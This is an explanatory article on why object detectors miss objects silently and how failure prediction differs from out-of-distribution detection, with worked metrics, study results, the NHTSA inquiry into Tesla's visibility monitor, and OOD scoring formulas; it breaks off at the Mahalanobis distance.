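# Predicting when an object detector will miss something, and how that differs from detecting unfamiliar inputs

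## How an object detector misses something without warning

Object detection is the task of finding every object of chosen kinds in an image and marking where each one is. A detector in a car might look for people, cyclists, vehicles and traffic signs, and treat everything else, such as trees and road surface, as background. It outputs a list of detections, each with a rectangle around the object (the bounding box), a class such as "pedestrian", and a score between 0 and 1 that represents the network's confidence in that class. Robots use these lists to map rooms and pick fruit, and driver-assistance systems use them to steer and brake.

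The detector's list may contain a false detection, which is an entry for an object that isn't there, or it may leave out a real object. Leaving out an object without any warning is a silent miss. For example, the planning software might receive a list that omits a pedestrian and drive as if the pedestrian weren't there. Engineers try to catch silent misses with a monitor, a component that watches the detector while it runs and can raise an alarm. Some monitors, called failure predictors, estimate whether the detector is wrong on the current image. Others, called out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors, flag images that differ from the data the detector was trained on. The two tasks partly overlap, and the extent of the overlap depends on what causes the misses.

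### From an image to a list of boxes

An example frame from a camera behind a windscreen shows a van ahead, a row of parked cars on the right, and a pedestrian stepping out between two of them. The design in *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) is old, but it is a good one to follow because it shows each step separately.

A convolutional network, the backbone, first turns the pixels into feature maps. These are coarse grids in which each cell holds a few hundred numbers that summarise the patch of image around it. Nothing corresponds to a person or a van yet.

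The detector then lays a fixed set of template boxes, called anchors, over every cell. Ren and colleagues used three sizes and three shapes, which makes nine anchors per cell and about 21,600 on a typical grid of about 2,400 cells. For each anchor, a small subnetwork computes an objectness score (how likely the box is to hold an object of any target class) and adjusts the box's edges to improve the fit. Only the boxes with the highest objectness, called proposals, go on to the next stage. Ren and colleagues needed no more than 300 proposals per image.

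A classifier then gives each proposal one score per class plus a score for "background", and a regressor adjusts the box once more. A dozen boxes may remain around the pedestrian, some with a high pedestrian score and some with a low one because they mostly contain parked car. The detector drops every box whose best class score falls below the score threshold, which the engineers choose.

Detectors compute the score in different ways. For one well-known family, the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives it as the product of three terms: the probability of the class given that there is an object, the probability that there is an object at all, and the expected overlap between the predicted box and the true one. If these are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 for the half-hidden pedestrian, her score is 0.27. A threshold of 0.3 would then discard the detection, even though the network gave a 0.9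 probability that any object there was a person.

The remaining boxes usually include several for the same object. To remove the duplicates, non-maximum suppression (NMS) ranks the boxes in each class by score, goes down the ranking, and deletes any box that overlaps too much with a higher-scoring one. The detector outputs the boxes that are left.

Faster R-CNN is a two-stage detector that first proposes boxes and then classifies them. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) explains that single-stage detectors such as YOLO and SSD skip the proposals and classify boxes at every grid position. For a 640 by 480 pixel image, a common configuration of Faster R-CNN passes 1,000 proposals to its second stage, while the single-stage RetinaNet classifies 163,206 anchors.

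Many recent detectors also drop NMS. The YOLO26 models, described in *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), learn to produce a single box per object, and transformer-based detectors output a fixed-size set of predictions in which each object should appear once. Most detectors built on convolutional networks still rely on NMS, according to Jocher and colleagues. All these designs still need some form of score threshold to separate the predictions worth acting on from the rest.

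### Counting hits and misses

To say that a detector missed something, one needs a rule for when a box counts as having found an object. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together:

IoU(A, B) = area(A ∩ B) / area(A ∪ B)

IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for identical boxes. Suppose the pedestrian's true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall. A predicted box of the same size that is 10 pixels too far to the right shares 3,000 pixels with it. Together the two boxes cover 5,000 pixels, so the IoU is 0.6. A 15-pixel shift lowers the IoU to 2,500/5,500, or about 0.45.

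The usual threshold is 0.5, so those five extra pixels turn a hit into a miss. *LFA* (2026), a method for predicting detector failures, uses a typical matching rule. Each detection is matched to the hand-labelled ("ground-truth") box of the same class with which it has the highest IoU, if that IoU is at least 0.5. Any unmatched ground-truth object is a false negative (a miss), and any unmatched detection is a false positive. The badly shifted box is therefore a false positive, and the pedestrian it failed to match counts as missed.

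With TP for the number of matched objects (true positives), FP for false positives and FN for false negatives, two ratios summarise the result:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Precision is the share of detections that are right, and recall is the share of objects that the detector finds. The miss rate is one minus recall. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) works through a street scene from KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings, with nine objects besides the recording car. The detector found five and reported no false ones, so its precision was 100% but its recall was 5/9, about 56%. One of the four missed objects was a cyclist, and the scene scores zero on the paper's own metric, which weights misses by how severe a collision could be.

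Lowering the score threshold tends to raise recall and reduce precision, because weakly scored pedestrians reappear along with shadows and signposts. Raising the scores themselves has a similar effect. In *Context-Guided Semantic Alignment for Feature Fusion Networks* (2026), the transformer-based detector RT-DETR had a precision of 0.743 and a recall of 0.571 at a fixed threshold. A modification that generally raised scores increased recall to 0.578 and reduced precision to 0.737. To avoid depending on one threshold, benchmarks plot precision against recall for all thresholds and take the area under the curve, called average precision (AP). Researchers rank detectors by the mean AP over all classes, or mAP.

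*LFA* points out that averaging a detector's score by class can hide an individual missed object, so the average is a poor guide to safety in single events. Its stricter rule labels a frame, meaning one camera image or lidar sweep, as an error frame if at least one ground-truth object that counts has no matching detection. A failure predictor should flag error frames.

The ground truth is also incomplete. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reports a re-examination of images from four standard datasets, including KITTI and Cityscapes, that found objects the original annotators had not boxed. If a detector also overlooks such an object, the evaluation does not count a miss, and if it finds the object, the correct detection counts as a false positive.

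### Where a pedestrian can drop out

It is hard to tell from a detector's output alone why it missed an object. In *What's in the Black Box?*, Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022) traced each object missed by two detectors, Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet, back to the component that lost it. They first checked whether any refined box overlapped the object with an IoU of at least 0.5. If one of those boxes also had the right class with a score of at least 0.3, the detector had found the object and then deleted it during duplicate removal. If there were overlapping boxes but none had the right class with a high enough score, the classifier was at fault. If no refined box overlapped the object enough, they checked whether there had been a good proposal before refinement.

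On COCO, the standard benchmark of everyday photographs, Faster R-CNN missed 28.8% of 36,335 objects and RetinaNet missed 32.7%. The shares below are percentages of those missed objects.

| Point of loss | What happens to the pedestrian | Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No candidate box | No proposal covers her well enough, or the good ones get a low objectness score and go no further | 20.0% | 5.9% |
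| Poorly placed box | A good proposal exists, and the regressor shifts it off her | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| Low score | Well-placed boxes exist, but no class reaches the threshold, so she counts as background | 58.2% | 77.9% |
| Wrong class | A well-placed box gets a passing score for some other class | 12.2% | 9.5% |
| Suppression | A worse-placed box with a higher score deletes the correct one | 7.1% | 6.6% |

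Most misses, then, were objects that the detector had boxed correctly but scored as background. The regressor, which positions the boxes, almost never caused a miss. Miller and colleagues compared their breakdown with TIDE, an earlier tool that sorts errors using only the detector's output. They found that the misses TIDE labels "localisation" came mostly from the classifier, which had scored a well-placed box below a worse one.

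The mix of causes changed with the surroundings. In images of objects that a person turned in front of a humanoid robot, confusion between classes became the main cause of misses. Its share was 44 to 55 percentage points higher than on COCO, probably because the training photographs contained few such viewpoints. In images from robots exploring tunnels and caves, 83% to 95% of the misses were objects scored as background. A breakdown from one benchmark therefore does not apply to a car or a drone, even when the detector is the same type.

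These percentages come from two detectors of the 2010s, both with anchor boxes, and Miller and colleagues left transformer-based and anchor-free detectors to later work. The results may differ for newer designs. A detector without NMS, for example, cannot miss a pedestrian because of NMS. But newer designs have had other weaknesses, and Jocher and colleagues describe one that affects small objects. During training, a common rule picks the positive examples for each object from the grid points inside its true box. An object smaller than the spacing of the finest grid may contain no grid point, and then it contributes nothing to training. Earlier YOLO models might therefore learn nothing from the smallest figures in a picture, such as distant pedestrians. YOLO26 has a rule that guarantees every small object some positive examples.

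Crowds are a well-known problem for duplicate removal, because the boxes of two people standing close together overlap like two detections of one person. The effect on average precision (AP) can be small even though a person whose box is deleted is missed. In tests on the CrowdHuman dataset in *Order Matters* (2026), adding non-maximum suppression (NMS) with a strict overlap limit lowered several detectors' AP by 0.1 to 0.3 points because it deleted true detections. A looser limit raised AP slightly but left more duplicates.

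Pedestrian detectors miss more people when part of the body is hidden. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) measured how the miss rate changes when particular joints are out of sight. The gap averaged 21.1% for ankles, knees and hips, 12.2% for wrists, elbows and shoulders, and 4.7% for points on the head. The joints with the largest gap are the ones hidden when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked car with her head and shoulders showing.

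A detector can miss a clearly visible pedestrian even when its threshold is very low. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025) trained 44 detectors on street scenes and tested them on 348 foreground pedestrians, meaning people in clear view and at least about 190 pixels tall. That height corresponds to a distance of 22 metres, the stopping distance they calculated for automatic emergency braking at 30 km/h. With the threshold at 0.01, so that almost any hint of a person counted, 37 of the detectors found all 348 pedestrians. The other seven still missed up to 0.29%, or one pedestrian in 348.

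The detectors found nearly every pedestrian only by also producing "ghost" detections, which are boxes unrelated to any pedestrian. At the operating point that minimised foreground misses, even the detector with the fewest ghosts produced 0.48 per image, or about one every two frames. A car could not brake for all of these. The required threshold also varied considerably between training runs of the same design, so engineers have to find it separately for each trained network.

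### Why a miss leaves so little to check

A false detection, unlike a miss, appears in the detector's output with a location, a class and a score. A monitor can therefore re-examine that part of the image, track the box over the next frames, or use lidar to check whether anything solid is there. The score alone is far from trustworthy. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024), a survey of monitoring methods, warns against using raw output scores to detect failures, since networks can be wrong with high confidence.

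When a detector misses a pedestrian, its output has no entry for that person, so there is no low score to serve as a warning. In a TIDE analysis by Miller and colleagues, 47% of Faster R-CNN's misses and 52% of RetinaNet's were classified as "missed", meaning that the tool could not match any box in the output to the object. For those objects, the output is the same as if they were not there. The car also cannot check its output against the right answer, because ground-truth labels are available during development but not once the robot is at work, as Rahman, Corke and Dayoub (2021) point out in *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception*.

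Some misses leave evidence in the detector's earlier stages. When Faster R-CNN scored an object as background, its proposal stage had reliably given the same region high objectness, meaning it was likely to contain an object. Miller and colleagues suggested that a warning system could look for regions with high objectness and no final detection, which is similar to how some monitors use a detector's internal features. There is less evidence when an object never got a proposal, and there may be none when the camera could not resolve the object through glare or fog.

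On the road, too, false detections are easier to notice than misses. From 2021 onwards, Tesla drivers complained of sudden slowing at highway speed with no vehicle ahead, which is what a false detection would look like from the driver's seat. According to *Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation Closed by Feds* (2026), complaints fell from 45 in 2024 to 19 in 2025 and three in the first part of 2026, after software updates, and the regulator closed the case. When the software misses a vehicle, nobody files a complaint unless the driver notices in time or the car hits it.

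### Tesla's degradation detection

The same regulator, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has an open case about the second kind of event. Tesla sells a driver-assistance system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which steers, accelerates and brakes while a human driver remains responsible. In mid-2021 Tesla began to give up radar and rely on cameras alone. Alongside that change it introduced a monitor, which NHTSA calls a degradation detection system, meant to recognise when glare, fog or dust has impaired the cameras and to alert the driver.

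NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's FSD in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility, and upgraded it to an engineering analysis, EA26002, on 18 March 2026. The opening document, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. The fatal crash, on 28 November 2023, killed a pedestrian, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. The alleged defect is that the system's monitor fails to detect the degraded state and warn the driver appropriately.

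In the crashes that investigators reviewed, the system failed to detect common road conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact, or both. NHTSA adds in its summary of the preliminary stage that Tesla's replies revealed more crashes in similar surroundings. In each of these, FSD "lost track of or never detected a lead vehicle in its path", and the driver got no warning or got one too late to react.

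Tesla started work on an update to the degradation detection on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. It later concluded from its own analysis that the update may have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. Tesla also described gaps in its data and labelling that prevented a uniform search for such crashes, which NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting.

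The monitor's performance figures are not public. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* counted 55 documents on the case page in spring 2026, nearly all of them blacked out or accompanied by Tesla's requests for redaction. In a letter of 2 July 2026, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asked Tesla for the true and false positives and negatives of two versions of the visibility monitor, along with the thresholds at which they trigger. It also asked why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. Another request concerns the trade-off between precision and recall: NHTSA asked which changes Tesla made to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and how those changes affected the number of misses. The agency noted that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that anything had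 impaired the system.

Tesla's answer was due on 12 August 2026. An engineering analysis is often the last step before a recall, but this one does not appear to have led to a recall yet. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, written after a Tesla struck a patrol car in California in October, describes the analysis as ongoing. So does *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？*, an AI-written digest published by the Chinese outlet 试驾备忘录 on 5 December 2026. The agency still describes the defect as alleged.

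## Unfamiliar input and model error are different things

Tesla's degradation detection system is meant to detect impaired cameras. Even if it worked perfectly, it would not warn when the driving software missed a vehicle on a clear day. In fog, it would raise an alarm whether or not the software had detected the car ahead. Every monitor that detects unusual conditions has these two limits. How much they matter depends on how often the object detector fails in ordinary conditions and how often it works in unusual ones.

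### Two targets for a monitor

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, defined the two things that a monitor can look for. Let X be the set of all possible inputs, f the network, and Ω(x) the right answer for an input x. The model scope of f is the set of inputs that the network gets right:

D_f = {x in X : f(x) = Ω(x)}

A perfect failure predictor accepts every input in D_f and rejects every other input. Guérin and colleagues call this task out-of-model-scope detection.

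The in-distribution domain, D_ID, is the set of inputs that come from the same distribution as the training data. A perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector accepts every input in D_ID and rejects all others. Nobody can write down this distribution for camera images, so researchers instead treat the test split of the training dataset as in-distribution and choose some other set of images as OOD.

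The in-distribution domain depends only on the task and the training data, while the model scope also depends on the network. Two networks trained on the same data therefore have different scopes, and retraining a network changes its scope. Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, compared two image classifiers of similar design, one trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and the other, CLIP, trained on much more varied data. On drawings, paintings and other renditions of ImageNet's objects, the ImageNet classifier was right 36% of the time and CLIP 61%. On new photographs collected in nearly the same way as ImageNet, the ImageNet classifier was right 72% of the time and CLIP 60%, so neither scope contains the other.

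The same algorithm can detect unfamiliar inputs or predict model errors. Most monitors build a description of the training data, often from the network's internal features, and flag whatever deviates from it. Guérin and colleagues therefore distinguish the two tasks by how researchers evaluate a monitor. Researchers can check its alarms against a label for unfamiliar images or a label for wrong answers. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) call these the "outlier label" and the "failure label" in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*.

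Other researchers define these terms differently. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) classifies monitors by the data they use. A monitor that uses only the input is an OOD monitor, and one that uses the network's features or output is an out-of-model-scope monitor. Under this rule, many published OOD methods would count as out-of-model-scope monitors. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) defines an input as out of model scope if the network's internal representation lacks the meaningful features that its predictions rely on. By that definition, an input could be out of scope even if the prediction happened to be right.

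### Four kinds of frame

Combining the two definitions gives four cases. The examples assume a detector whose training images show city streets in summer.

| | The detector finds everyone | The detector misses someone |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar frame | A pedestrian crosses a sunny street, and the detector finds her. | A pedestrian steps out between parked cars with her legs hidden. The training data hold many such scenes, but the detector misses her. |
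| Unfamiliar frame | Light snow is falling, and the detector finds the pedestrian anyway. | A pedestrian walks past in a long hooded coat, and the detector misses him. |

The coat example is adapted from Ferreira and colleagues, who describe a pedestrian detector that is trained in summer and then has to detect people in winter clothes.

A perfect OOD detector flags both frames in the bottom row, and a perfect failure predictor flags both frames in the right-hand column. Both flag the hooded coat, and neither flags the sunny street. The OOD detector accepts the frame with the parked cars because it resembles the training data, so it doesn't flag the miss. It does flag the snow, although the object detector found the pedestrian there. Guérin and colleagues treat errors like the one between the parked cars as a threat to safety, and alarms like the one in the snow as a loss of availability,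 the engineering term for a system's readiness to do its job.

Roboticists had noticed the problem of needless alarms earlier. *Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty* (2018) gives the example of a robot that has to avoid collisions. A new wall colour is unfamiliar but should not confuse the robot, while an unfamiliar obstacle should make it less certain that its path is clear. The paper's method responds only when the parts of the image that matter for the task are unfamiliar.

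### The operational design domain

Engineers also define an operational design domain (ODD), the set of operating conditions for which they specifically designed a driving system. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) takes this standard definition from SAE J3016. The conditions can include weather, place, time of day, traffic and type of road. ASAM's *OpenODD Concept Paper* gives two examples: a slow shuttle on fixed urban routes with pedestrians and cyclists, and a motorway system that works only on divided four-lane roads in dry weather.

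People write down the ODD before the system goes into use. The in-distribution domain results from the data they collect, and the model scope results from training, so the three may not match. An ODD may include rain although the training data contain hardly any. Common road conditions can also cause errors. In its inquiry into Tesla's visibility monitor, NHTSA describes glare, fog and airborne dust as relatively common during driving. Conversely, training data can fall outside the ODD. When Dario and colleagues defined an ODD for a system that finds runways during landing, only 64% of the 12,212 training images in a public dataset fell inside it.

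A monitor for the operational design domain (ODD) is often the simplest kind to build, because it can check written rules with other sensors. A position sensor can show that a shuttle has left its route, and a rain sensor can show that the road is no longer dry. Guidance from the University of York on autonomous systems requires the vehicle to detect when its operating conditions no longer hold and then hand control to a human driver or reach a state of minimal risk, even if the object detector is still working well. Regulators are also adopting the concept. In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026), and their guidance document, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, covers ODDs.

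An ODD monitor cannot replace a failure predictor. The pedestrian between the parked cars appears in daylight on an ordinary city street, so the scene is inside any reasonable ODD for city driving.

### How many errors a perfect OOD detector catches

Suppose a car's camera records 10,000 frames, of which 5% are unfamiliar. The detector makes an error on 10% of the familiar frames and 40% of the unfamiliar ones.

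| | Frames | Error frames |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 9,500 | 950 |
| Unfamiliar | 500 | 200 |
| All | 10,000 | 1,150 |

A perfect OOD detector flags the 500 unfamiliar frames. It catches 200 of the 1,150 errors, or about 17%, and 300 of its 500 alarms (60%) are needless. The error rate among the frames it accepts is 10%, compared with 11.5% without a monitor. This is still better than flagging 500 frames at random, which would catch only about 5% of the errors. A perfect failure predictor would flag exactly the 1,150 error frames.

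The general formulas are short. Let u be the share of unfamiliar frames, e_u the error rate on unfamiliar frames, and e_f the error rate on familiar ones. For a perfect OOD detector,

share of errors caught = u·e_u / (u·e_u + (1 − u)·e_f)

share of alarms that are needless = 1 − e_u

A better OOD detector cannot improve these figures, because the formulas already assume a perfect one. They change only if the object detector or its surroundings change. If the object detector failed on only 1% of familiar frames, the OOD detector in the example would catch 68% of the errors. If the error rate on familiar frames stayed at 10%, a fifth of all frames would have to be unfamiliar for the OOD detector to catch half of the errors.

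Training the network to be more robust makes the OOD detector's alarms less useful, even though the OOD detector itself has not changed. If this training lowers the error rate on unfamiliar frames from 40% to 20%, the car becomes safer, but 80% of the alarms are now needless and they catch fewer than 10% of the errors.

### Experiments with a perfect OOD detector

Guérin and colleagues tested how large these effects are in real networks. They started with three public datasets of small images. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and SVHN contains digits from house numbers. For each dataset, they took two trained classifiers, a DenseNet and a ResNet, and treated the test split as in-distribution.

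They then paired each dataset with nine sets of OOD images. Three sets contained novelty, meaning images from other datasets whose classes the network had never learned. Three contained covariate shift, meaning known objects under changed conditions, here extra brightness, blur and coarse pixels. Three contained adversarial inputs, meaning images that an algorithm had slightly altered to make the network fail. This gave 27 OOD datasets and, with two networks each, 54 test scenarios.

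The researchers knew which images they had added, so they could use their own labels to simulate a perfect OOD detector and count how many of the classifier's errors it would catch. When the added images showed novel classes, it caught a median of less than 93% of the errors across 18 scenarios. It caught a smaller share with covariate shift and adversarial inputs. Every novel image it flagged was a classifier error, because a classifier cannot correctly label a class that it doesn't have. With covariate shift and adversarial inputs, the classifier had correctly labeled a substantial share of the flagged images.

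The 7% would be much larger in a stream where novel images are rare. The ResNet misclassified 6.3% of the familiar CIFAR-10 images, so by the formula above, a perfect OOD detector would catch 94% of its errors if half of all images were novel, but only 46% if 5% were. Test sets with a large share of OOD images therefore make OOD detection look like a better safeguard than it would be on an ordinary drive.

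### The best monitor depends on the target

Real OOD detectors are imperfect, and a developer has to choose among them. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors on the 54 scenarios, first on recognising OOD images and then on recognising model errors. Two monitors compare an image's features with those of the training data, and four compute a score from the classifier's output. For each pair of monitors, the researchers used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check whether one was reliably better.

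The results depended on whether the target was model errors or out-of-distribution (OOD) images. Outside-the-Box, a monitor that draws boxes around the features of the training images and flags anything outside them, clearly caught the largest share of errors but had no such lead on OOD images. The benefit of ReAct, which clips extreme values inside the network, was clearest when the target was errors. Someone who chose a monitor from the OOD results could have picked the wrong one for catching errors.

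The ranking of two OOD detection methods can depend on whether familiar images that the classifier got wrong count as in-distribution. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) compares GradNorm, which uses the network's gradients, with the plain softmax score, which is the classifier's highest class probability. It measures the share of OOD images that a monitor wrongly accepts when it is set to accept 95% of in-distribution images. The softmax score was 27.54% worse than GradNorm when all familiar images counted as in-distribution, but 16.55% better when only the correctly classified ones did.

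In a larger study, Jaeger and colleagues compared methods from four research fields. They measured the error rate among the images that a monitor accepts, averaged over all possible thresholds, so lower is better. The table shows their results for one classifier, a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100. It compares the softmax score with the Mahalanobis distance, an OOD method that measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training classes.

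| Test images | Softmax score | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Unseen kinds of known classes | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| Corrupted (noise, blur, weather) | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| New classes from Tiny ImageNet | 25.5% | 22.2% |
| New classes: house numbers | 45.6% | 47.0% |

The OOD method did better only on some new classes. Jaeger and colleagues found that, across all their datasets, no method from the literature beat the softmax baseline over a realistic range of failures. Averly and Chao found that the softmax score was generally best at detecting errors on familiar images and on known objects in new styles, but that no method was consistently best on new classes.

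The target also affects how to build a monitor. All training images are good examples of familiar input, but those that the network gets wrong are bad examples of safe input for a monitor meant to recognise errors. The ResNet in the experiments misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. When Guérin and colleagues left such images out while fitting a simple Outside-the-Box monitor, it caught 77% of errors on average, up from 75%, with almost no change in the share of justified alarms. The gain was small but consistent across the 54 scenarios.

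### "Unfamiliar" has no sharp edge

Evaluating an OOD detector requires deciding which images are OOD. Guérin and colleagues showed how arbitrary that decision can be by brightening the CIFAR-10 test images in steps. The ResNet's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the original images to 80.4% at brightness factor 2, 55.2% at factor 3, and 37.9% at factor 4.

No step in this series marks the point where familiar images end. If factor 2 counts as OOD, a perfect OOD detector rejects many images that the network mostly classifies correctly. If only factor 4 counts, the detector accepts images at factor 3, where the network is wrong almost half the time. Errors on individual images don't consistently follow the factor either. The network recognised one cat at all four levels and misclassified one frog in its unmodified picture. By contrast, the failure label is clear at every level, because each answer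 is either right or wrong.

Novelty is easier to define, since a dinosaur is plainly not one of CIFAR-10's classes. But researchers still disagree about whether "out-of-distribution" (OOD) should mean only novelty. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that most work treats only new classes as OOD, while some includes covariate shift because it can greatly reduce accuracy. The survey also defines OOD inputs by the purpose of detection, as those to which the model cannot, or should not, generalise. This definition is closer to the idea of model scope.

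Guérin and colleagues argue that people can't reliably label which images are OOD for a network, because images that are hard for people are not always hard for a network. They also cite a mathematical result that, because images have so many dimensions, even ordinary test images almost never lie between training images, so a network has to extrapolate for nearly every new image. Strictly speaking, only the training images are certain to be in-distribution.

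### What carries over to object detectors

Most of this evidence comes from classifiers, which give one label to a whole image. Guérin and colleagues expect their definitions to extend easily to other tasks. Their definition of the model scope does apply to object detectors, but a detector returns a list of boxes, so using the definition requires first deciding what counts as a correct list.

Dario and colleagues count an image as wrong if the detector misses any object or reports a false one. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, count only missed people. The same detector therefore has a different scope under each rule, and changing its score threshold changes the scope too. Lowering the threshold can bring a frame into the scope because the detector now finds a half-hidden pedestrian. If false detections count as errors, it can also push out a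 frame where the detector now reports a shadow as a person.

The number of objects also matters. If a detector has a 10% chance of missing each pedestrian, independently of the others, it has a 10% chance of missing at least one in a frame with one pedestrian and a 41% chance in a frame with five. A miss can therefore be more likely on a crowded familiar street than in an unfamiliar scene with one pedestrian, even if the unfamiliar conditions triple the chance of missing that pedestrian to 30%.

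A classifier must choose one of its labels, so it is always wrong about a new class, but a detector can correctly return no box. If a dog crosses the road and the detector has no class for dogs, the frame counts as correct as long as the detector finds the objects it does have classes for. Alarms on novel images are therefore always justified for a classifier, but not for a detector. The dog is still an obstacle, however, and a monitor that learns only from missed pedestrians may never flag it.

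Zimmermann and colleagues tested one detector, YOLOv8, on images of people from COCO, the dataset on which it was trained, and from six unfamiliar sets. It found 64.3% of the people in the ordinary COCO photographs and 66.1% in images with rain, snow or fog, but only 13.2% in cartoons and 9.5% in tattoos. The people in the weather images may have been easier to find, but the results still show that unfamiliarity alone is a poor guide to how many people the detector will miss.

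The researchers also adapted three OOD methods to the detector and measured how well they separated images with a missed person from images without one. They used AUROC, here the probability that the monitor gives a random image with a miss a higher alarm score than a random image without one. On the familiar photographs, the three methods reached only 52.5% to 54.3%, where 50% is chance. On the unfamiliar sets, one method stayed at chance, and the other two reached 66.2% and 68.9%. The definitions predict the result for familiar photographs, because these images all resemble the training data and a measure of unfamiliarity can do little to separate them.

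### The case for OOD detection

The case for OOD detection is stronger than these results suggest, partly because nobody can collect examples of all future failures in advance. A failure predictor that learns from examples needs images on which the detector failed, and developers have only the failures in their own data. A network may make few errors on its training images, as the ResNet did with 127, and these may not resemble the errors it will make on the road. Guérin and colleagues worked within this constraint by building all six of their monitors from the training data alone, without any examples of unsafe input. Such a monitor can only measure how far an image departs from what the network has already handled.

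Unfamiliar input can also make the failure predictor itself unreliable. Zimmermann and colleagues trained a failure predictor on labelled misses. Its AUROC for images with a missed person fell from 92.9% on familiar photographs to 80.3% on the six unfamiliar sets. This was still better than the OOD methods, which had not learned from any labelled misses. On two of the unfamiliar sets, though, an OOD method was better at rejecting risky images. In the sketches accepted by the best OOD method, the detector found 34.1% of the people, compared with 29.5% in those accepted by the failure predictor. In the runway tests by Dario and colleagues, a monitor that read the detector's internal features also performed poorly on corrupted images, so they recommend filtering out clearly unfamiliar images before a failure predictor judges the rest.

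*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes monitors that watch for gradual shifts in the incoming data, which a failure predictor that checks frames one at a time is not designed to detect. Such a shift can trigger retraining of the model and the OOD detector, and a revision of the safety case, the documented argument that the system is safe enough to use. In *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (2022), Sinha, Sharma and colleagues argue that roboticists should judge the competence of the whole robot in unfamiliar conditions. For example, a car may be unable to brake in time in heavy snow even if its detector is still right.

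These arguments support using an OOD detector alongside a failure predictor, but they do not show that a high score for recognising unfamiliar images means few silent misses. Guérin and colleagues recommend scoring monitors on how well they catch the model's errors and including unfamiliar images in the test. Ferreira and colleagues add that the test should cover every threat identified in the safety analysis, because a monitor that catches errors in fog may not catch them when a pedestrian wears an unfamiliar coat.

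## How out-of-distribution detectors score images and boxes

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector computes a score for each input and flags the input as unfamiliar when the score crosses a threshold. Developers usually set the threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass. Most methods use an existing network without retraining it and differ mainly in which of its internal values they use.

A classifier's second-to-last layer summarises the input as a feature vector z, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The last layer turns z into one raw score per class, called a logit. The formulas below follow *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025), which adapted out-of-distribution detection methods to object detectors.

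### Scores from the logits

The maximum softmax probability, the softmax score of the previous section, turns the logits c_1 to c_K into probabilities that add up to 1 and takes the largest one:

MSP = max_j e^(c_j) / Σ_k e^(c_k)

The method treats a low value as a sign of unfamiliar input. It fails when the network makes a confident prediction for an object of a class it never learned.

The energy score adds up the same exponentials without dividing by anything:

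E = −T · log Σ_j e^(c_j / T)

T is the temperature, a constant usually set to 1. With this score, a high value indicates unfamiliar input. The score depends on the overall level of the logits, whose meaning varies between networks, so it can work well in one design and badly in another.

Suppose a network has three classes and gives an image logits of 4 for pedestrian, 1 for car and 0 for cyclist. The exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3. The softmax score is 54.6/58.3, or 0.94, and the energy is −log 58.3, or −4.07. The table adds two variations.

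| Logits (pedestrian, car, cyclist) | Softmax score | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 1, 0 | 0.94 | −4.07 |
| 0, −3, −4 | 0.94 | −0.07 |
| 4, 0, 4 | 0.50 | −4.70 |

In the second row every logit is 4 lower. The softmax score stays the same because the change cancels out in the division, but the energy rises by 4, so the image looks less familiar. The third row could be a person pushing a bicycle. The softmax score drops to 0.50, which suggests an unfamiliar image, but by the energy score it is the most familiar of the three.

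### Scores from the features

For the Mahalanobis distance, developers first compute the mean feature vector μ_c of each class and one covariance matrix Σ, which describes how widely the features spread around those means. The score of a new input is its distance to the nearest class:

D(z) = min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

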